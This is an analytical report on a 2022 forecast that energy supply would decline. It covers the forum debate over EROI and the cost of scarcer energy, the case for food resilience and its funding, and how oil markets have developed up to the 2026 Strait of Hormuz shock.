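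| Measure | Sudden shock | Decline of 2% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stocks of fuel, food and medicine | Cover the first weeks or months | Run out within a few years |
| Rationing plan | Needed immediately | Useful if shortages come in steps |
| Crops diverted from animals to people | Large and fairly quick | Works as diets change |
| Seaweed and leaf protein | Valuable if harvests fail | Needed only if ordinary farming fails or costs more |
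| Fertilizer made with solar power | Helps only if already built | Farmers can add it over time |
| Training in low-energy farming | Too slow to start afterwards | There is time, if it starts early |
| Repairable tools and printed instructions | Useful if already distributed | Useful |
| Shortwave radio network | Useful if phones and the internet fail | Little use |

Work on diets, fertilizer, farm training and repairable tools helps whether energy supply falls gradually or abruptly. These measures take years to put in place, so they are the strongest candidates for early work. A rationing plan is also worth having because it costs little, and a bank failure or an exporter keeping its oil could make a gradual fall abrupt for a particular country.

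Biteau told Robin that such a breakdown was likely enough to justify "building some lifeboats, just in case". Robin asked what the lifeboats were, and thought that people should probably store more food but that stockpiling copper or lithium seemed a poor investment. Robin was also unsure how this compared with helping people in trouble now. Biteau answered that he meant more than stockpiles. Farming needs a steady flow of oil, gas, phosphorus and water and a working financial system, and he wanted to make it depend less on all of these because nobody could rebuild it in 61 days.

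That makes the proposal much narrower but doesn't give it a budget or a first project. Robin replied that the solutions would depend on how long they had to last and how much of the world they had to feed, but suggested better recycling, including recycling the nutrients that now pass from farms through people into the sea. Recycling saves energy and reduces mining, so Robin could support it while rejecting most of Biteau's forecast.

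### Cuba and North Korea

Cuba and North Korea both lost much of their oil supply when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Biteau used them to argue that a country's response can matter more than the size of the shock. North Korea's government was too inflexible to adapt, and hundreds of thousands of people died in a famine. Cuba rationed food, set up cooperatives and moved towards farming with few chemicals, helped by having enough people trained in organic methods to teach others. But Biteau acknowledged that Cubans went hungry, that the climate helped and that the country still imports 60–80% of its food.

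Estimates of deaths in the North Korean famine range from roughly a quarter of a million to more than three million. Cuba had nothing comparable, although Cubans lost weight and more than 50,000 of them developed a nerve disease that doctors linked to poor nutrition. Farming methods account for only part of the difference. Cuba legalized the use of US dollars in 1993 and opened farmers' markets in 1994, and money from tourists and relatives abroad could pay for imported food. North Korea had a shorter growing season and far less foreign currency, and floods destroyed crops in 1995.

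The farmers' markets fit a comment that Advanced Science News quoted in its report on the yield research. The commentator argued that organic agriculture "is not the solution", because farm households respond to economic incentives and need an economy that lets new solutions develop. Farmers need both training and a reason to sell what they grow.

Cuba never stopped depending on imported fuel. In October 2024, during a fuel shortage, its largest power plant broke down and the whole national grid failed, leaving around ten million people without power. The grid failed several more times over the following year. Although Cuba is good evidence that rationing and improvisation can save lives after a shock, it is therefore weak support for the claim that a country can adapt comfortably to using less energy.

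### Could an industrial society recover?

Biteau's objection to judging a catastrophe by industrial recovery depends on how hard it would be to rebuild without easily accessible fossil fuels. The philosopher William MacAskill discussed this problem in *What We Owe the Future*, published the same month as Biteau's posts. MacAskill thought recovery was likely even after a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, but he considered the loss of these fuels one of the main reasons it might fail. He argued for leaving coal in the ground partly so that survivors could use it.

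They agree about the risk and differ mainly on how likely it is. Survivors would have some advantages over the people who first industrialized, including books, improved seeds and a great deal of refined metal in ruined cities. Biteau's proposal to store practical knowledge on durable materials would add to these advantages. But without cheap coal, survivors would struggle to melt that metal on a large scale.

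The disagreement affects how much a longtermist should pay to prevent a collapse. Call the chance of recovery *r*, the value of a future with industry *V₁* and the value of a future without it *V₀*. Ignoring the suffering during the collapse itself, the expected loss is

loss = (1 − r) × (V₁ − V₀)

Biteau had doubts about rebuilding, which lower *r* and make a collapse worse. But he also expected industrial society to decline even without a catastrophe, which brings *V₁* closer to *V₀* and shrinks the loss from a collapse. If he is right on both counts, preventing a collapse could matter less to the far future than MacAskill's view implies.

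People who died in a famine would be harmed just as much even if industry recovered three centuries later. Counting deaths, and the years in which people cannot meet their basic needs, would therefore suit Biteau's proposals better than asking whether industry returns. It also does not require settling how much coal is left.

### Who pays for resilience now

Funding for this work has shrunk since 2022. ALLFED sought $800,000 in its *ALLFED emergency appeal* (2025) and warned that without it, it would have to cut half its budget. By November 2025 it had halved its team and programmes. To keep its core staff and main projects going for a year, it still needed about $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders. It explained that since 2024 most funders of work on catastrophic risk had moved the vast majority of their efforts to AI and to biological risks that AI makes worse.

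The field depends heavily on ALLFED. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* cites a survey of the research literature in which four of the ten most prolific authors on existential and global catastrophic risk are associated with the group. Some of the projects that need funding are small. About $30,000 would let students work for another year on a design for turning cars into emergency generators and transport, which is close to the low-tech work Biteau had in mind.

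In August 2026 EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants, announced it was closing its Long-Term Future Fund. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's managers wanted to do other work and found some of their favourite grants legally awkward to make. They planned to give about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

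The successor concentrates on AI safety and governance. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the new fund will support nuclear and biological work only where it overlaps with AI, partly because the fund's team has little expertise in those areas. The old fund had already been giving mostly to AI work for several years, but its remit was broad enough to include an application on low-energy farming, and the new fund's remit probably is not. ALLFED now presents food resilience partly as a defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, which might help some projects get money from AI funders. Preparing for a slow loss of energy would be much harder to present that way.

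Longview Philanthropy is also closing its broader Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had relied on these two funds to distribute gifts for reducing catastrophic risk, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). It approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. It plans to evaluate more in early 2027. Until then, a donor who wants to fund research on feeding people with less energy would probably do best to give directly to ALLFED.

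## 2022 to 2026: objections to the forecast, Biteau's revisions and the energy record

After the contest prize, Biteau added a note to *The great energy descent (short version)* saying that it was apparently the "Most Underrated EA Forum Post in 2022", which he had not expected. Readers argued with him in the comments for months. One admirer urged effective altruists to read all the posts and the supplement before objecting. Another reader, a fellow at the US Department of Energy in the 1990s, recalled a well-known remark that the world is always at peak oil. He thought the posts would age like *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 book in which Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famine. Biteau answered that a finite resource has to peak eventually, and asked which country could make up for the decline of all the others.

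Biteau was right that oil production must eventually peak, but we can infer little from that about when it will. The more useful objections were about what scarcer energy would cost.

### Denkenberger on the cost of scarcity

Denkenberger's estimate that scarcer energy would slow growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year is simple to reconstruct. If energy takes 8% of the economy, 92% remains for everything else. If its share doubles over 30 years, 84% remains. The yearly loss is

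1 − (0.84/0.92)^(1/30) ≈ 0.3%

With underlying growth of 2% a year, the economy outside energy would still be about 65% larger after 30 years, instead of 81%. Energy would have to take up about half of the whole economy by the end of that period for the rest to stop growing.

Biteau replied that the 8% share understates how much depends on energy. He argued that the price of oil counts towards GDP at the petrol station, then again in the price of trucking and of everything the trucks carry. Denkenberger doubted that this multiplied the cost. He compared it to a carbon tax, which people pay partly on fuel and partly through the price of other goods, without the total burden exceeding the total tax. He also wanted an economist's opinion.

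Biteau's better argument was about Germany. Russian gas supplied roughly a tenth of the country's energy, so by Denkenberger's reasoning its loss should reduce German GDP by only 0.5–0.8%. Biteau asked what the German government would say to that. Denkenberger answered that an abrupt loss does far more damage than a gradual one. If energy's share of the economy jumped from 8% to 10% in one year, that alone would cancel a year's growth. Depletion would be much slower. If oil supply fell short of expected demand by another 2% each year, the shortfall would reduce total energy by only about 0.8% a year.

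The German example was soon tested when Gazprom shut the Nord Stream pipeline on 31 August 2022, the day Biteau posted, and never reopened it. German output shrank by less than 1% in both 2023 and 2024, much closer to the small estimate than to a collapse. But Germany could buy gas elsewhere, which not every country could do in a worldwide shortage. The government also spent heavily to protect households and firms, and chemical companies cut production sharply.

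Biteau also pointed out that prices can jump even when supply changes slowly. Oil became several times more expensive between 2002 and 2008, although production had not really fallen. Denkenberger's calculation does not account for such jumps. Another commenter agreed that a price spike can cause a recession, but not that the recession would be permanent. They argued that once people have adjusted to expensive energy, rising productivity lets the rest of the economy grow again. Their example was American health care, which by their rough figures grew from 7 or 8% of the economy in the 1980s to around 20% while other sectors kept expanding.

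Biteau's own numbers weaken his rule that a recession follows when energy reaches 8–10% of GDP. In the same thread, he put energy at 6.5% of world GDP in 2021 and about 13% in 2022, yet the world economy grew by about 3% in 2023.

### Why EROI does not give the cost

Biteau had written that if solar panels had an EROI of 2:1, about half of society's resources would go into producing energy. A commenter called this a clear mistake. At 2:1, a society needs twice as many panels as it would if making them took no energy. Whether it can afford twice as many depends on what they cost:

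annual cost = net energy needed × EROI/(EROI − 1) × cost per unit of energy produced

The EROI term is 2 at an EROI of 2:1 and about 1.1 at 10:1. It says nothing about the price of a panel.

In the commenter's example, the world uses about 150 million gigawatt-hours of energy a year, so at an EROI of 2:1 it would have to produce 300 million. That would take roughly 150,000 gigawatts of solar panels. At $1 per watt, the panels would cost $150 trillion, and replacing them every 20 years would cost $7.5 trillion a year, less than 10% of world GDP. The annual cost would be around a third of GDP at $5 per watt and about 1.5% at 20 cents.

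The $7.5 trillion figure is too low for a real energy system. It omits costs that Biteau listed, including storage, power lines and new transport. It also omits interest, which at 5% would raise the annual payment on the panels to about $12 trillion. But the example still shows that the same EROI is compatible with very different costs, which is all the commenter needed to show.

Another reader defended Biteau with an assumption from biophysical economics, a school that treats economic value as embodied energy. If a dollar's worth of energy equipment takes as much energy to make as a dollar's worth of anything else, then energy's share of GDP is roughly 1/EROI, or half when EROI is 2:1. The conclusion follows, but the assumption is doubtful. By Biteau's figures, energy's share of GDP doubled between 2021 and 2022. It rose because energy became more expensive, since the world's EROI cannot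 have halved in a year.

Biteau dropped the claim from his supplement. He still thought a complex society needs a high EROI, and cited an estimate that transport requires at least 3:1 when the energy for its roads and trucks is included. The commenter replied with an imaginary robot that builds solar panels in space and beams the surplus energy to Earth. Because the robot uses nothing from Earth, the commenter argued, people would not care whether its EROI was 100:1 or 1.01:1. Biteau objected that the lower figure would require 10,000 times as many panels. The correct figure is about 100 times, which would still matter a great deal if people on Earth had to pay for the panels.

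### Substitutes, storage and models

Robin, who works with integrated assessment models professionally, thought Biteau kept treating cost problems as material shortages. Companies can make batteries from iron and solar cells without rare metals. They choose other materials because those perform better at current prices. Robin also pointed out that Volvo already sold electric trucks. Biteau had not known this and became more optimistic about trucks, though he still doubted that manufacturers could replace the diesel fleet in time.

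Robin asked for an example of a society that collapsed because it could not buy a commodity. Nineteenth-century farmers depended on guano, a fertilizer that people were using up much faster than seabirds replaced it, but chemists learned to make fertilizer from nitrogen in the air. Biteau suggested Syria and Venezuela, whose collapses some analysts blame partly on falling oil production. Robin replied that both had depended on selling oil, which is a different problem from being unable to buy it. Biteau answered that the world had never faced a long global oil shortage, because other regions could always cover a shortage in one place. That leaves the question open, but it also means history provides little support for his more alarming scenarios.

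Biteau and Robin also disagreed about whether renewables were already slowing down. Biteau cited research that classed their growth as stalling in many countries, and Robin checked three of them. Between 2019 and 2021, solar output rose from 15.1 to 26.8 terawatt-hours in Spain and from 44.9 to 49.0 in Germany, while wind output in New Zealand rose from 2.26 to 2.64. Robin concluded that the method misclassified temporary delays as permanent limits. Biteau accepted that this weakened the finding, but cared more about steel, cement, fertilizer and long-haul trucks, where the switch from fossil fuels had barely begun.

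Responding to *The great energy descent (short version)*, the computer engineer Wei Dai questioned the assumption behind the most severe projected metal shortages, that a grid would need a month of battery storage. Wei Dai suggested that a grid could use batteries for daily storage and handle the seasons with spare capacity, fossil fuel backup or lower demand. Denkenberger added that wind power peaks in winter and solar power in summer. Biteau replied that spare capacity also requires energy and materials, and that factories have to run 60–90% of the time to pay for themselves. He did not want to rely on finite fuels for backup. But backup plants that run for only a few weeks a year would burn little fuel, so Wei Dai's suggestion removes much of the metal problem for at least several decades.

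Robin was particularly critical of MEDEAS, the model Biteau had used to show energy limits reducing GDP. In MEDEAS, demand is held fixed and supply falls short of it, so the model cannot show how much GDP would fall. It also assumes that recycling rates cannot improve. Biteau called these important limitations. Robin agreed that other models leave things out too, but thought it much easier to list the omissions than to show that they would change the results.

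By the end, Robin expected resource constraints to slow growth somewhat and described the outcome as "Economically unfortunate, sure, but not an extinction risk".

### The argument from oil futures

Another commenter asked why oil for delivery in ten years cost less than oil for delivery the next month. Anyone confident that oil would become scarce and expensive could expect to profit by buying the ten-year contracts. Biteau replied that nobody can predict oil prices and that traders care mostly about the short term. The commenter conceded that few people trade contracts so far ahead, but pointed out that a price can be hard to predict without being too low on average.

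The futures are good evidence against a lasting rise in the price of oil, but weaker evidence about future production. Prices could stay low because electric vehicles reduce demand or, on Biteau's theory, because buyers cannot afford to pay more. He did not expect prices to rise steadily as production fell, so production figures are a better test of his forecast.

### What Biteau changed his mind about

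Biteau wrote his last long reply to Robin after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, probably in 2023. He said that renewables were improving faster than almost anyone had anticipated, so papers about them became obsolete within a few years. He also acknowledged that he had underestimated how well people could adapt, and that there were problems with the Finnish study behind his estimate of the task. He now gave a higher probability to a transition in which energy supply keeps growing.

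He also talked less about 2050 and worried more about disruption before then. Trucks, steel, cement, fertilizer and plastics still depended almost entirely on fossil fuels, and replacing even half of that equipment would take a long time. He doubted that batteries were spreading fast enough to cover seasonal shortages. He thought the world economy increasingly resembled a Ponzi scheme, since it needed ever more capital and energy to keep investors confident.

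Biteau did not give new probabilities for these views. He had put the chance that substitutes would grow too slowly at 95%. Lowering it to 70%, for example, would have reduced the estimated chance of an energy descent from 88% to 65%.

Biteau had been drafting a longer answer to the common objections, but a project for EA France, the movement's French organization, left him little time. The project produced a guide to helping the environment, with Biteau as its main author. EA France published it in French in 2023 and in English in January 2025. The guide covers energy depletion in one cautious paragraph, which says that fossil fuels will probably start to decline in the coming decades and that renewables may not replace them quickly enough in trucking, heavy industry and fertilizer production.

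Some of the guide's recommendations fit poorly with his 2022 advice. It suggests donating to groups that promote small nuclear reactors and alternative proteins, but he had wanted only limited effort on new energy and had downgraded cultured meat. The guide was for people who already wanted to protect the environment, which explains part of the difference. It also repeats his earlier concern that clean energy may add to total consumption instead of replacing fossil fuels.

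Biteau has also worked on insect farming, and announced a national observatory on the industry in a post listed under the EA Forum's *France* topic. This work is consistent with his view that work on farmed animals keeps its value if energy declines. In November 2026 his Forum profile still included the prediction that humanity would reach energy limits before an extinction event. This is only weak evidence of his current view, because people often leave old profiles unchanged.

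### Oil and its substitutes since 2022

Several of Biteau's dated claims now have an answer, but most of the important ones do not.

| Claim in 2022 | Status in November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Oil production peaked in 2018 (50%) | False |
| US oil production had peaked, as many executives believed | False |
| Russian oil production peaked in 2019 | Not contradicted |
| Saudi oil production peaks in 2027 | Not yet due |
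| World oil production peaks before 2030 (70%) | Not yet due |
| Energy causes a major financial crisis within ten years (70%) | Not yet due; the period ends in August 2032 |
| Fossil fuels peak before 2050 (93%) | Not yet due |
| Total energy production starts to decline before 2050 (90%) | Not yet due |

World oil supply was 105.4 million barrels a day in October 2026, 2.9 million less than a year earlier, according to the IEA figures in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Supply in October 2025 was therefore about 108.3 million, compared with a little over 100 million in November 2018, the month Biteau thought might remain the record. These totals include biofuels and liquids from natural gas, so the gap is smaller for crude oil alone. Biteau had given a 2018 peak only even odds, so this result is weak evidence about his judgement in general.

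The United States was much of the answer to his question about which country could make up for the others. American crude production reached a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to JPT's *EIA Predicts Near-Term US Production To Remain Near 2025 Levels*, compared with about 12.3 million in 2019. The US Energy Information Administration, EIA (2025), reported that most of the growth in 2024 and 2025 came from the Permian Basin, a shale region in Texas and New Mexico. Production therefore depends on wells that decline quickly. The agency forecast a fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027, but at the time it also expected low oil prices, which discourage drilling even where plenty of oil remains.

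Russia's oil output has not regained its 2019 level. Sanctions, production agreements with OPEC and the war in Ukraine have held it down, so the record cannot show how much depletion contributed. The Saudi claim was never clearly about depletion, since a country can also stop expanding because it expects too few buyers. In July 2022, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said the kingdom would raise its capacity to 13 million barrels a day by 2027 and could not go further. In January 2024, the government told the state oil company to stay at 12 million instead.

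Electricity has done best among the substitutes. Solar generation roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and the price of battery packs fell by more than a quarter. In 2025 renewables produced more of the world's electricity than coal for the first time in the modern era (LSE 2026). But world fossil fuel consumption set a record in 2024, so Biteau was still right that renewables had mostly added to the energy supply.

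Trucks are changing faster in some places than Biteau expected. Electric models made up nearly 2% of trucks sold worldwide in 2024, but more than a fifth of heavy trucks sold in China in the first half of 2025. Steel and fertilizer production have changed much less. In June 2025 the steelmaker ArcelorMittal abandoned plans to convert two German plants to cleaner production, despite an offer of €1.3 billion in subsidies. Low-emission hydrogen, which fertilizer makers could use instead of hydrogen from natural gas, still accounts for less than 1% of hydrogen production. His narrower worry about heavy industry has therefore held up much better than his original doubts about solar power and batteries.

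### The oil shock of 2026

On 28 February 2026, war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped. According to OGN's *Strait of Hormuz crisis reshapes global oil markets*, oil flows through the strait fell from around 20 million barrels a day to 2.7 million, and benchmark crude reached a record $144 a barrel in early April. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, told Fortune (2026) that the world was losing about 13 million barrels a day, compared with 5 million in each of the two oil crises of the 1970s.

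Depletion did not cause the shortage. Less than three weeks before the war, EIA (2026) forecast that production would keep exceeding demand and that Brent, the main international benchmark, would average $58 a barrel that year. The shock is still a useful test of what happens when oil suddenly becomes scarce. From March to September, supply averaged 8 million barrels a day, or roughly 7.5%, less than a year earlier. At a decline of 2% a year, supply would take almost four years to fall that much.

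Countries coped partly by using less oil. Demand was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third. Countries also drew on stocks. Cui (2026) reported in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* that by October these had fallen by 462 million barrels since the war began. The IEA concluded in *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) that these stocks, alternative routes and suppliers, and flexible refineries had prevented far more severe effects on demand.

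By November the IEA expected supply to exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the fourth quarter, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). Brent still cost about $96. The agency expected supply to average 108.1 million barrels a day in 2027, Cui reported. If that happens, 2027 will set an annual record, and a peak before 2030 would have to come in 2027, 2028 or 2029.

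The shock had not caused a financial crisis comparable to 2008 by November 2026. That counts somewhat against Biteau's 70% forecast, since the world had just lost more oil than in any previous crisis. However, people knew that the missing oil was still in the ground and that exports could resume. The forecast also did not require depletion to cause the crisis, so a crisis set off by another war could fulfil it without showing that Biteau was right about oil running short.

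Supplies of diesel, the fuel Biteau had worried about most, were the slowest to recover. Attacks on Russian energy facilities helped keep diesel scarce in November even as crude became plentiful. IEA members planned to release another 71 million barrels from emergency reserves by the end of February 2027, including 15 million barrels of diesel. According to Xinhua, the IEA thought electric vehicles and better fuel efficiency were holding down demand for road fuel. But most of the world's trucks and tractors still run on diesel.
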